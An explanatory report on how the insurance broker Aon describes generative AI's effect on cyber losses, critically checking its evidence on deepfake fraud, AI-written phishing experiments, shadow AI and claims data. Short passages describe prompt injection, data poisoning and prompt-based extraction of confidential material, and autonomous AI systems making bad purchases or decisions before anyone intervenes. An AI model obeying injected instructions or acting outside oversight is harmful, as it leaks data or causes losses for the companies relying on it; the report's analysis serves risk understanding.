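# Aon on generative AI, cyber risk and cyber insurance

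## Aon's role and its account of how AI changes cyber risk

Aon plc is one of the world's largest insurance brokers, with headquarters in Dublin and clients in more than 120 countries. A broker arranges insurance for companies, while insurers carry the risk and pay the claims. Since the mid-2020s Aon has published reports, market commentary and US Senate testimony on generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound and computer code on request) and its effects on cyber losses and cyber insurance. Aon says AI amplifies risks that companies already insure, from payment fraud to lawsuits against directors, and advises clients to check how far their existing policies would cover such losses.

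### The broker's business

Aon (2026) reported total revenue of $17.2 billion for 2025. About half of that, $8.5 billion, came from Commercial Risk Solutions, the unit that includes insurance broking, according to Insurance Age's *Aon posts improved 6% commercial organic growth for 2025*. Aon's *Form 10-K* for 2023, its annual filing with the US securities regulator, includes cyber among the unit's specialties, along with fields such as surety and trade credit. Aon also arranges reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy to protect themselves, so an insurer it negotiates with on one client's behalf may also be a client.

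When Aon arranges cyber insurance, the client first gives it a submission describing the client's business and security. Aon takes the submission to several insurers, whose underwriters decide whether to cover the client, at what price and on what terms. Large companies often cannot get all the cover they want from one insurer, so the broker combines several in layers, known as a tower. One insurer pays the first few million dollars of a loss, and the others pay only once the layers beneath them run out.

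Brokers typically earn a commission, which is a percentage of the premium, or a fee agreed with the client, and insurers may also pay them fees, according to the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator. Aon therefore tends to gain when companies buy more cover, and its reports also serve as sales material. In Aon's *Executive Welcome* (2025), the introduction to that year's cyber report, its global cyber leader Brent Rieth called the time "ideal for businesses of all sizes to enter the cyber insurance market". A year later, Aon argued that insurance makes up only a small part of cyber spending and that many firms keep significant exposure on their own balance sheets, according to Mixides (2026) in *Cyber risk is having a greater financial and operational impact on businesses*. Both statements may be true, but Aon is likely to emphasise risks for which it can arrange cover.

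The same position gives Aon information that few others have. An insurer knows its own policies and claims, but Aon deals with many insurers and can see which ones cut their prices, what wording they offer and which clients file claims. More than 90 insurers took part in its North American cyber placements in 2025, according to its 2026 market report, *Cyber and E&O*, although roughly 80 percent of the premium went to the top 20. The *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, uses a figure on ransom payments from Aon's client records. Aon's information is limited to its own clients, who may differ in size and security from companies that buy elsewhere or buy no cyber insurance.

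### CyQu, the Cyber Risk Analyzer and the consulting arm

Besides placing insurance, Aon offers advice and software. The Cyber Quotient Evaluation, or CyQu, is a questionnaire that scores a client from 1 to 4 on 35 security controls in nine areas. The controls include backups, phishing drills and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Most of the largest cyber insurers accept the completed questionnaire as their main application document, according to Aon's *Behind the Data* (2025), and Aon aligns it with the requirements of more than 65 insurers. Clients fill in one form instead of many and learn how they compare with their peers, while Aon gets a database, which covered more than 10,000 clients by 2025. Clients answer the questions themselves and, because they are applying for insurance, have a reason to present their security favourably, though a false answer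 can put their cover at risk.

The Cyber Risk Analyzer estimates a client's exposure in financial terms. It simulates losses from events such as a data breach or a system failure, using Aon's claims records and research by its consultants, and then applies different insurance programmes to those losses. The output is a "total cost of risk", essentially the premiums the client would pay plus the losses it would absorb. A company choosing between a $10 million and a $20 million policy can compare them on that basis. Aon presents the tool as part of its service to clients on its product page, *Cyber Risk Analyzer*. Such a model depends on past losses, and the record is thin for some losses involving AI, as Kalinich (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee on Aon's behalf in *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*.

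Until 2025 Aon also owned a business that investigates cyber break-ins and tests clients' defences. In June Aon (2025) agreed to sell it to LevelBlue, a security company, together with a group that advises on intellectual property lawsuits. The deal covered about 300 specialists and included Stroz Friedberg, a well-known incident-response firm. LevelBlue (2025) completed the purchase on 1 August. Aon kept its broking business, CyQu, the Analyzer and a cyber risk consulting practice. The sale matters for the evidence because Aon had counted its forensic team's threat data among the sources of its 2025 cyber report. Aon no longer employs that team, though the two companies agreed to keep working together.

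### Limits, retentions and the policies that respond

A hypothetical wholesaler's cyber policy shows how a loss is divided between insurer and buyer. The policy has a limit of $5 million, which is the most the insurer will pay, and a retention of $100,000, which is the part of each loss the wholesaler bears. A lower limit, or sublimit, of $250,000 applies to social engineering losses, which begin when someone tricks an employee into handing over money, data or access.

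Ransomware, malicious software that locks a company's files until it pays, then shuts the warehouses for a week and costs the wholesaler $2 million. The wholesaler bears the first $100,000 and the insurer pays the remaining $1.9 million. The next year, a fraudster with a cloned voice persuades a clerk to transfer $2 million. The sublimit applies to this loss, so the insurer pays $250,000 and the wholesaler loses $1.75 million. The policy pays 95 percent of the first loss and 12.5 percent of the second, although both are the same size. Much of the practical argument about AI and insurance is about whether a sublimit like this one will apply to a loss.

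Cyber policies usually cover losses from computer attacks, data breaches and system outages, including the costs of investigators and lawyers, lost income, and claims from people whose data leaked. A crime policy covers theft and fraud, and is often the first policy to check when an employee has sent money to an impostor. An errors and omissions (E&O) policy applies when a customer claims that a firm's professional service or technology product failed. Kalinich placed deepfakes (synthetic audio or video that imitates a real person) under crime policies and "hallucinations" (false statements that language models present as fact) under E&O. Matt Chmel, who heads Aon's cyber business in North America, says in the Aon market report that a company developing AI technology needs professional liability or technology E&O cover.

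One incident can involve several policies. If a chatbot leaks customer records, the company that runs it may claim on its cyber policy for the breach, while the company that built it may need its E&O policy for the faulty product. Andrew Mahony, Aon's head of cyber solutions in Asia, uses the term "silent" AI cover for policies that neither expressly cover nor exclude a client's uses of AI. He recommends that clients test their policies against each use before a loss occurs.

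### From three exposures to six

Mahony's remark comes from Aon's *The Role of Risk Management in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an article that followed an event in Singapore. Aon wrote it after the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to a security product disabled computers around the world. The article lists three categories of risk: generative AI cyber-attacks, "unsecure exploration" of AI uses, and the unintended impacts of adopting AI.

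As examples of attacks, Aon cited criminals who impersonated a chief financial officer on a video call and defrauded a business of $25 million, and tools such as FraudGPT that help criminals write malware faster. Unsecure exploration occurs when a company rushes to keep up with competitors and skips its own legal and security checks. An attacker may then corrupt the data from which a system learns, or use crafted prompts to make the system disclose confidential material. Unintended impacts can arise without an attacker, as when a company may have to answer for what its chatbot told a customer, or its directors may face an investigation for overselling its use of AI to investors.

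Aon's *AI Risk 2026* lists six exposures and puts convincing fraud first. Criminals can now produce personalized messages in bulk and imitate a trusted voice or face during a live call to trick employees into sending money. Aon's example is again the $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup.

Compromised models and data pipelines also cause losses. A company that downloads an AI model from a public site may import malicious code with it. Attackers can also hide instructions in outside text that an AI system reads and may follow, a technique known as prompt injection. Aon cites a 2025 case in which researchers found that prompt injection into a database tool could let an attacker run code on the machine. The resulting losses are the same as in any other break-in: stolen data, downtime and cleanup costs.

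Aon is concerned that the behaviour of autonomous systems, which plan and act by themselves, can change without a new version or an approval step. Managers then have no obvious point at which to review the controls, and a system could make a series of bad purchases or decisions before anyone steps in. A company that depends on outside AI services is also exposed to its suppliers' failures. When a model's host goes down or leaks data, its customers lose service or confidentiality through no fault of their own, and many may be affected on the same day.

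Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. When someone pastes a contract or a patient list into a personal chatbot account, the employer has no record of what was shared, which makes it harder to meet its legal duties and respond to a leak. Aon's last heading, legal and reputational harm, covers lawsuits over copyrighted training data, privacy investigations and false output, such as a lawyer's brief with invented citations. The consequences are legal fees, penalties, settlements and lost trust.

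Most of this was already in the Asian article in some form. Shadow AI appeared there as something that made other risks worse, and reliance on suppliers appeared mainly as a reason to review contracts. The main addition is autonomous behaviour, which Aon may have added late. When the trade outlet TechInformed covered *AI Risk 2026*, it listed five categories and left out autonomous systems, though the reporter may have missed a heading. Aon has since described another danger. In July 2026 Aon (2026) urged British companies to strengthen their defences and quoted a letter in which the government warned that AI can find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them. Unlike a persuasive fake, such an attack does not depend on deceiving an employee.

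Aon's lists rest on the argument that AI "is not a single risk" but an overlay on existing risks in cyber, professional services, employment, intellectual property, product liability and directors' liability. This argument has considerable merit, because forged payment requests, infected software, supplier outages and staff who send files home all existed before generative AI, and insurers have long experience of them. Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers, takes a similar view, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026).

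The argument is weakest on autonomous systems. Kalinich told the senators that insurers had not designed traditional policies for machines that act on their own, and that it is unclear whether the developer, the company or the individual user should be responsible for a mistake. A known type of loss can also occur on a scale insurers are not used to. They can absorb an outage at one client much more easily than the same outage at thousands, and losses on that scale could strain the market even if AI never produced a new type of claim.

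### The speakers and the documents

Rieth, now head of global cyber solutions, speaks for the whole cyber business. Adam Peckman, who leads cyber risk consulting worldwide, is quoted in *AI Risk 2026* as wanting companies to revise their governance as the technology changes. Kalinich is Intangible Assets Global Collaboration Leader, which covers emerging risks in intellectual property, cyber and AI. Tracy-Lee Kus, who runs Aon's Global Broking Centre, is more urgent than these three. In a London speech on 22 April 2026, reported by Insurance Times, Kus said that the market had not yet built the infrastructure for systemic cyber events and had 36 months to do so. David Molony, who heads the cyber business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, is more measured. In Aon's 2025 podcast *Resilience and the Rising Stakes of Cyber Risk*, Molony described AI as a multiplier for attackers and also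 for defenders, who use it to detect threats faster.

Aon's *Global 2025 Cyber Risk Report* (2025) has 14 chapters on claims, prices, security controls, industries and regions, based largely on Aon's own records. No chapter is about AI, and in the contents list only the summary of the Asia-Pacific chapter mentions it. Aon's 2026 market report updates the prices and claims and includes a short passage on AI. Mixides (2026) covered that report on 8 June in *Aon reports soft cyber and tech E&O insurance market*. Aon has also issued a set of predictions, *Cyber 2026*, and a survey of business leaders' worries, which it announced in *Geopolitical Volatility Surges into Top 10 Business Risks for the First Time*.

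*AI Risk 2026* discusses AI in the most detail but uses the least of Aon's own data. Its twelve notes cite outside sources, including McKinsey, Stanford University, the security companies CrowdStrike and Netskope, and press reports. Its figures on phishing, shadow AI and harmful incidents therefore depend on those organisations' data and methods.

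## Evidence on deepfake fraud, AI phishing and data leakage

Aon's warnings about fraud, phishing and shadow AI draw on a criminal case in Hong Kong, an experiment with university recruits and a security company's records of how employees use AI tools. Important details about some of the figures were dropped before Aon published them.

### The Arup fraud

In mid-January 2024 a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer (CFO) in Britain. The sender wanted help with a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee had doubts at first but put them aside and joined a video call with what looked like the CFO and other colleagues.

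The fraudsters faked everyone on the call except the employee, who recognised the headquarters finance staff they were imitating, according to The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting*. The false CFO spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and then ended it abruptly. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). The fraudsters also approached other Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls.

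The employee discovered the fraud about a week later, after contacting the British headquarters. Police received a report on 29 January and told the press about the case on 4 February (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. Its spokesman said that the loss had not affected the firm's financial stability and that nobody had compromised its internal systems. Whether systems were compromised can affect which insurance policy would pay.

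In June, Hong Kong's security chief, Tang Ping-keung, said police believed the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, using public video clips and voices of the people they imitated, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. That would explain the one-sided conversation and the hurried ending. It also makes the case a weaker example of the live impersonation that worries Aon, because a recording cannot respond to unexpected questions.

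Aon has cited the fraud since 2024. In a press release about cyber risk in Australia, Aon (2025) added that criminals had since copied the attack there "at smaller financial scale". Aon named no victims and gave no amounts or number of cases, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The claim is still plausible because the method needs little equipment and a broker may hear of losses that its clients never make public.

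The Arup case shows that a fake meeting can overcome an employee's suspicion and that a large company can lose HK$200 million before anyone notices. An insurer cannot tell from this case how often such frauds happen. That would require knowing how many criminals attempt and how many fail, and failed attempts rarely make the news. Repeated reports of the same fraud can also make the evidence look larger than it is. CrowdStrike's *How adversaries are using GenAI for social engineering attacks* lists a $25.6 million deepfake fraud from February 2024, which is almost certainly the Arup case, dated by the month police announced it.

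Attempts to count such frauds have produced very different numbers. In the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a legislator cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in early 2024. Tang replied that there had been only three cases of deepfake video fraud since the previous year. A survey by the research and advisory company Gartner (2025) found that 62 percent of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack within 12 months. Tang counted deepfake video frauds known to the police, whereas Gartner asked about attacks of any size, including those on automated processes. Gartner's figure does not show how many organisations lost money. Both numbers could be right, but insurers need data on losses to set premiums.

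### Two checks on payments

Aon recommends countering this kind of fraud with "out-of-band verification", which means confirming a request through a second channel, and with approval by several people for unusual transactions. For example, an employee who receives payment instructions by email or on a video call rings the supposed sender on a number from the company directory, never one that came with the request. Aon's *A Resilient Response to Social Engineering Risks in Asia Pacific* extends the rule to changes in payment details and access rights. It also advises companies to agree in advance when staff should pause a transaction to check it.

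At Arup, the first of these checks would probably have worked, because contact with headquarters eventually exposed the fraud. The 15 transfers averaged about $1.7 million each, so even a call after the first one could have saved more than $23 million. A second approver is a less certain protection. The fraudsters had contacted several members of staff, and a colleague who had also seen the false CFO might well have approved the payments. The second person needs to verify the request independently of the first.

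The main advantage of both checks is that nobody has to recognise a fake. Aon also wants companies to train employees to detect synthetic media, but that skill will lose value as fakes improve, whereas a call to a known number works equally well against a perfect imitation. Aon gives no figures for how much money these controls save, but the case for them is still strong because they take only a phone call and some delay. They also help a company buy insurance, since Aon says insurers in the Asia-Pacific region expect to see second-channel verification and documented approvals.

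### The origin of the 54 percent figure

Aon reports in *AI Risk 2026* that around 54 percent of recipients click the link in AI-written phishing emails, compared with about 12 percent for "traditional attacks". It credits both figures to CrowdStrike, which attributes them to "a 2024 study". They match the results of Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular target.

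The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants expected marketing emails and did not know anyone would record their clicks. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

The control group received a nearly generic message about a research seminar, adapted from ordinary spam, and 12 percent clicked. Human experts wrote the second group's email, which offered places on research projects and had a deadline and a plausible academic sender, and 54 percent clicked. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an individual email, and 54 percent clicked here too. The fourth group received similar AI emails that a person could correct before the tool sent them, which raised the click rate only to 56 percent.

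Aon's two numbers are therefore accurate, but the comparison omits the human experts, who did exactly as well as the AI. CrowdStrike had already left them out when it described the 12 percent group as "human-crafted" phishing, and Aon called the same group "traditional attacks". Readers of either company could easily conclude that phishing emails written by AI are more than four times as effective as those written by people. The experiment compared tailored messages with a generic one, and the tailored messages did better whether AI or human experts wrote them.

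The AI tool and the experts tied, but the experts sent the same text to their whole group, while the AI tool wrote a different email for each person. Experts who had researched every target might have done better.

The more important result is the low cost of automation. When the researchers did the tool's work by hand for four targets, they spent about 34 minutes on each. The tool did it for roughly four cents. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. A criminal who once had the resources to research only a finance director can now research everyone in the finance department. Aon's clients therefore have good reason to worry even if AI is no more persuasive than a skilled person.

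Each group had only about 25 people, so 12 percent is three people and 54 percent is 13 or 14. The 95 percent confidence intervals, or ranges of plausible true rates, run from about 35 to 71 percent for the AI emails and from 4 to 30 percent for the control message. The gap is real, but its size is uncertain, and university recruits who had signed up for emails may be easier to persuade than a company's accounts department. The rates could also be too low, since only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up. The journal article *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same 101 people, so it does not count as a second experiment.

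AI had improved quickly by then. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with 112 people, in which 30 to 44 percent clicked on emails written by GPT-4. The rate was 69 to 79 percent for emails that people wrote using an expert method.

### A larger trial

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested AI phishing on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Given only an email address, their software searched the web for it, used AI models to build a profile from the first five results and wrote an email from a suitable false sender, such as a conference organiser. For comparison, an experienced security researcher wrote to 100 employees by hand, with five minutes to study each person and two minutes to write.

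| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Tailored by people | 54% (one text for the whole group) | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI, checked by a person | 56% | not tested |

All the rates were much lower than in the smaller experiment, and this time the human expert clearly beat the AI. Generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this probably overstates the effect, because only employees with information about themselves online could receive tailored emails. Among similar employees who received generic emails, 3.3 to 7.6 percent clicked, depending on the subgroup.

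Two limits of the trial make AI look weaker than it is. The university had warned its staff about the exercise a week before the emails began, and the researchers used small models that ran on their own hardware. They found in an informal test that ChatGPT produced better profiles, and newer models may close the gap with the human expert. The university also let the emails through its spam filter, which could have made AI look stronger. This may have mattered little, since the filter caught only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

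The software's speed mattered more than the human expert's skill. The software wrote 4,010 emails in about 50 hours on one graphics processor, at less than three cents each. The expert took seven minutes an email and could have written about 430 in that time. At the click rates in the trial, the expert's emails would have attracted roughly 100 clicks and the software's 400. Both experiments therefore point to the same danger, that competent attacks are cheap to produce.

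After someone clicks a phishing link, the criminal still has to obtain a password or a payment to cause a loss, and multi-factor authentication or a blocked website can prevent that. Netskope, which monitors and filters its customers' internet traffic, found that monthly clicks on phishing links in ordinary workplaces fell from 119 to 87 per 10,000 users in a year. This rate does not account for how many phishing emails users received, so it does not contradict either experiment. Netskope expects the decline to be short-lived as attackers make more use of AI.

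### Personal AI accounts at work

Employees can also leak data with no criminal involved. Whatever they paste into a chatbot goes to the company that runs it, which may store it or use it to train later models, depending on the terms of the account. If the account is personal, the employer cannot control those terms or delete the conversation. AI systems with access to a company's files can also retrieve a document and send it to an outside service without anyone pasting it, and Netskope warns that they can do so much faster than a person.

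Aon's main figures on the subject come from Netskope's customer records from October 2024 to October 2025. The share of generative AI users who used personal accounts at work fell from 78 to 47 percent, while the share who used employer-managed accounts rose from 25 to 62 percent. The share who used both grew from 4 to 9 percent, perhaps because the approved tools lacked features or were less convenient.

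Aon reports this as a drop in "usage", which is easy to misread because the percentages are shares of people who use AI tools, and the number of those people tripled in the average organisation. If a company went from 100 AI users to 300, the number with personal accounts would have risen from 78 to 141, even as their share fell. According to Netskope, only about 15 percent of users in the average organisation use AI apps in a given month, so unapproved use through personal accounts would involve around 7 percent of the workforce rather than nearly half.

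Shadow AI has continued to change since then, at least in Europe. Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure* reports that personal use fell from 79 to 43 percent, while the share of people who switch between personal and managed accounts rose from 7 to 15 percent.

None of these figures measures a loss. One employee may use a personal account to reword a public announcement, which harms nobody, while another may put patient records into an approved tool against company rules. Netskope's count of data policy violations, such as attempts to send confidential code to a chatbot, is a closer measure of data leakage. The average organisation had 223 violations a month, twice as many as a year earlier. Source code accounted for 42 percent, and regulated data, such as health and financial records, for 32 percent.

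The number of prompts grew sixfold in the same period, so detected violations per prompt fell by about two-thirds. Netskope thinks many violations go undetected because half of organisations have no enforceable data protection rules for AI apps. This explanation is reasonable, but Netskope sells software that enforces such rules, and some of the extra prompts may have been harmless. Even a confirmed violation leads to an insurance claim only if the data reaches someone who should not have it, or if a regulator or customer takes action. Netskope's data supports Aon's advice to provide approved tools and set clear rules on what staff may paste, but it cannot be used to estimate the cost of a leak.

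### The forecast for 2027

Aon also predicts in its 2026 market report that nearly one in five cyberattacks will use generative AI by 2027, repeating a sentence from its 2025 report. The likely source is a press release of 28 August 2024, in which Gartner (2024) predicted that 17 percent of "total cyberattacks/data leaks will involve generative AI" by 2027. The release is mainly about spending on security products, and Gartner did not explain there how it arrived at the number.

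Seventeen percent is closer to one in six than to one in five. Gartner's text, though not its subheading, also includes data leaks, which could cover an employee pasting a customer list into a chatbot, whereas Aon mentions only attacks. The forecast's age is a bigger problem. Gartner made it less than two years after ChatGPT's release, and Aon was still using it in 2026 without adjusting it for what had happened since.

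It is unclear from more recent data whether 17 percent was a good estimate. CrowdStrike found that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89 percent in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike*. AI's share of attacks can't be calculated from this growth rate without the total number of attacks. CrowdStrike also found that attackers mostly used AI to improve existing methods, which fits Aon's view of AI as an overlay on familiar risks.

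Gartner's forecast may be impossible to verify, because a victim usually cannot tell whether a criminal used a chatbot to write an email or malware. Gartner also did not specify what counts as AI involvement. The 17 percent figure could easily prove too low if any such help counts, or it could be too high if AI has to play a decisive part in the attack.

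## What Aon's claims, survey and price data show

Aon publishes data on claims, prices and security controls, but none of it shows which losses AI contributed to. Aon therefore infers any link between AI and claims from broader trends. Its surveys measure what executives worry about, and its price data mostly reflects competition between insurers.

### The data behind the 2025 report

Aon's 2025 cyber report lists its sources in the final chapter, including CyQu scores that 3,226 clients reported in 2024, prices from more than 1,300 US clients, and claims records from Aon's broking, reinsurance and forensic teams. Aon also used the dark-web sites where ransomware gangs name their victims. None of these sources has a stated category for AI. For example, CyQu can show that a company runs phishing drills, but not whether a chatbot wrote the email that fooled an employee.

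The report also analysed 1,414 cyber events that appeared in the media, rather than clients' claims, to study share prices. Aon's *Top risk leaders feel unprepared* (2025), a New Zealand press release dated 4 August, reports that 56 of them became "reputation risk events" that cut shareholder value by an average of 27 percent. Aon had revised the counts a month earlier, to 1,407 cyber events and 49 reputation risk events, in *The Five Drivers That Can Help Mitigate Growing Reputation Risks* (2025).

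The 27 percent figure is less alarming than it looks because it is an average only of companies whose value fell. Aon counts an event as a reputation risk event only if it dominates the news about a listed company and the company's value falls within the following year. In an earlier Aon study of 47 prominent cyber attacks, 17 of the companies gained value. Neither result bears directly on AI, because Aon sorted the newer events by technique, such as ransomware or stolen passwords, and not by whether the attacker used AI.

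### Asia-Pacific fraud claims

Aon links claims to AI most directly in *Asia-Pacific’s Commitment to Cyber Security Pays Off* (2025), the regional chapter of the same report. In 2024, cyber incidents in the region rose by 29 percent and claims by 22 percent. Social engineering incidents rose by 53 percent, and social engineering and fraud claims by 233 percent. Aon attributes the 53 percent increase to a rise in AI-driven deepfake attacks.

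The chapter gives little evidence for that statement. Aon gives no number of incidents or claims, does not define a social engineering incident and does not say that anyone checked whether the cases involved AI. It also links the same 53 percent to deepfakes that governments apparently used to confuse voters in the 2024 elections. Such deepfakes would rarely lead a company to claim on its insurance.

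The 233 percent figure has similar problems. Its footnote cites a newspaper article about North Korean hackers, not Aon's claims records. Aon applies the figure to "deepfake social engineering and fraud" in the text, to social engineering and fraud generally in the summary, and to all "fraud-related cyber insurance claims" in the press release. Ordinary invoice fraud would count under the last two descriptions but not the first.

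The size of the problem is also hard to judge from a percentage without the number of claims. A rise from 3 claims to 10 is 233 percent, and so is a rise from 300 to 1,000. One active gang could cause the first, while the second would force insurers to reconsider their prices. The starting number was plausibly small, because only about 6 percent of potential buyers in the region have cyber insurance. Aon also says insurers there remained profitable and had no significant losses that year.

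Claims can rise for many reasons besides AI. Insurers were entering the Asia-Pacific market and competing for new clients, and more policies produce more claims even if attacks stay constant. Companies may also have become better at detecting fraud or more willing to report it. Aon's global chapter, *Ransomware Payouts Decline Despite Growing Cyber Claims Frequency* (2025), attributes a 22 percent rise in US incidents partly to wider insurance buying and pressure to disclose incidents.

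The global chapter also contains the best evidence against a general surge in deepfake losses. Fraud and social engineering "remained flat" in 2024 in Aon's global data, most of which comes from the United States. American companies are rich targets and criminals could use the same tools against them, so a wave of successful deepfakes should have shown up there too. Asia-Pacific may still have differed, perhaps because AI translation made it easier for foreign criminals to write in local languages.

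Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because it counts claims per 100 policies, which removes the effect of selling more policies. Chubb is the largest cyber insurer in the US by premium. In Australia and New Zealand, its claim rate dropped considerably after 2021, although the average claim generally became more expensive. Aon reports that incidents across Asia-Pacific rose by 134 percent between 2020 and 2024. The two companies have different clients and cover different areas, but the contrast shows how much a reported trend can depend on the measure used.

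### Payment fraud in insurers' records

Resilience is a cyber insurer whose clients have average revenue of about $2 billion. Its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) traces 85.3 percent of the insurer's losses in the first half of 2026 to phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud, up from 17.7 percent two years earlier.

This is weaker support for Aon's warnings about fake payment requests than it looks, because transfer fraud made up only 9.2 percent of losses and 4.7 percent of claims. Extortion, including ransomware and threats to publish stolen data, accounted for 73 percent of losses. Resilience classifies each loss both by how the attacker got in and by what the attacker did next, so the same loss can count as both deception and extortion. At least 58 percent of all losses must have come from extortion that began with someone being deceived. Employees' mistakes therefore cost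 Resilience much more by letting in extortionists than by sending payments to impostors.

The growth from 17.7 to 85.3 percent is also misleading, because it is growth in a share. In early 2024, attacks on suppliers caused 81.5 percent of Resilience's losses. When those losses almost disappeared, every other cause took up a larger part of a smaller total. Resilience publishes the number of claims per 100 policies, the proportion that led to a loss and the average size of those losses. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of total losses:

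| Half-year | All losses per 100 policies | Social engineering share | Social engineering losses per 100 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | $2.6 million | 17.7% | $0.47 million |
| Second half of 2024 | $2.5 million | 41.3% | $1.04 million |
| First half of 2025 | $1.9 million | 46.9% | $0.90 million |
| Second half of 2025 | $1.2 million | 75.2% | $0.92 million |
| First half of 2026 | $0.7 million | 85.3% | $0.63 million |

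By this estimate, social engineering losses rose by about a third over two years, not fivefold, and peaked in late 2024. The latest figure will increase as Resilience settles more claims, so the apparent decline in 2026 may not last.

Resilience attributed none of its losses in the first half of 2026 to AI-specific attacks, such as prompt injection or the misuse of autonomous agents. It believes that AI has made social engineering more convincing, but supports this with an example rather than a measurement. A chief financial officer joined an audio-only meeting and heard AI-generated voices of the chief executive and a well-known lawyer discussing an urgent acquisition. The officer wired the money, and Resilience then helped recover all of it through the bank.

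That case shows how loss data can understate the use of AI, because the deepfake worked but the stolen money was recovered. Resilience's data is good evidence that new kinds of AI attack were not yet costing its clients much, but it cannot show how many ordinary frauds were committed with help from a chatbot.

Chubb also warns about cloned voices, but its example of payment fraud involved only an email. A new employee received a message that seemed to come from a longtime supplier and changed the supplier's bank details without calling to check. The company lost more than $100,000, which its cyber policy reimbursed because the policy had a cybercrime endorsement. A call to the supplier would have prevented the loss, and a similar call would probably have prevented the Arup fraud.

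Both insurers have something to sell. Resilience offers security services along with its policies, and Chubb promotes its own AI cover over rival products. Their data is still useful for checking Aon's claims because insurers have to pay for the losses they count.

### Surveys of worry and readiness

Nearly 3,000 risk managers and executives in 63 countries answered Aon's largest survey, the Global Risk Management Survey, in 2025. They ranked cyber attacks and data breaches as the greatest current risk. AI was outside the top ten, but respondents expected it to be eighth by 2028. Only 13 percent had quantified their cyber exposure, according to Aon, which sells tools for doing so.

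These rankings show what worries executives, and those worries can affect what they buy and which controls they fund. The rankings are weaker evidence about losses, since a risk may rank highly because it is in the news. If only 13 percent of respondents had made a calculation, few can have based their answers on one.

*EMEA businesses need to strengthen cyber resilience for the AI era* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026) reports a smaller Aon webinar poll of 75 organisations from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which asked directly about AI. Only 18.5 percent had updated their risk assessments to include AI. Another 51.8 percent had measured their general cyber exposure without a specific focus on AI, and 28.3 percent had not quantified their risk recently.

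Of the respondents, 32.1 percent were confident in their ability to manage AI-related threats, 50.6 percent were "somewhat confident" and 4.8 percent were not confident. Most of the published percentages fit a total of 81 answers better than 75, so some organisations may have answered more than once. With 81 answers, the 18.5 percent would be about 15 people. People who attend a cyber webinar may be more interested in the subject than their peers, so the average company could be even less prepared than the poll suggests.

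The article's claim that companies in the region "believe they are unprepared" depends heavily on the poll's middle category. Only 7.4 percent chose "not prepared". Another 65.4 percent chose "somewhat prepared", which could describe a company with a sensible but unfinished plan.

Aon reports in its Asia-Pacific chapter that 98 percent of chief risk officers are "somewhat" or "not ready" to manage new AI risks. It does not say how many officers answered, when or where it asked them, or how many chose each option. The footnote reads only "Aon global analysis". In the same passage, Aon does name the survey behind its figures that 79 percent of businesses use or intend to use AI and that 32 percent have a formal inventory of their generative AI. The 98 percent figure should carry almost no weight until Aon publishes the sample. Even if it is accurate, it would show how ready risk officers feel,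 not that AI has caused losses.

### More incidents, costlier ransomware

In Aon's newer US data, clients reported 1,228 cyber and E&O incidents in 2024, and Aon says the number rose by 38 percent in 2025, which would bring it to about 1,700. But a reported incident may cost the insurer nothing, because companies often notify insurers as a precaution and many losses are smaller than the retention. Aon's *Cyber Risk Insurance Market Remains Buyer-Friendly* (2025) acknowledged that it was unclear how many ransomware incidents led to an insurance payment.

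In 2024, US insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without payment and 9,941 with payment, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market*. For excess policies, which form the upper layers of a tower, unpaid claims outnumbered paid ones by more than 20 to 1. A client may notify every insurer in its tower about an incident even if only the lowest layer has to pay.

NAIC found that claims rose nationally by almost 40 percent in 2024 while the number of policies stayed flat, so new policies do not explain the increase. Privacy lawsuits are a more likely cause of at least part of the recent growth. At Resilience, the share of claims over wrongful data collection rose from 7.3 to 16.7 percent in a year. Many of these claims were about tracking code on websites, and most of the suits concern technology older than generative AI.

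The average ransomware claim in Aon's global data nearly doubled, from $374,400 in 2024 to $713,200 in 2025. A few very large claims can cause such a jump, and Aon publishes neither the median nor the number of claims. The average can be far above the median. In late 2024, Coveware, a company that handles ransomware cases, recorded an average ransom payment of about $554,000 and a median of $111,000. Claims in 2024 may also have been unusually low, since the average ransom that Aon's clients paid fell by 77 percent that year.

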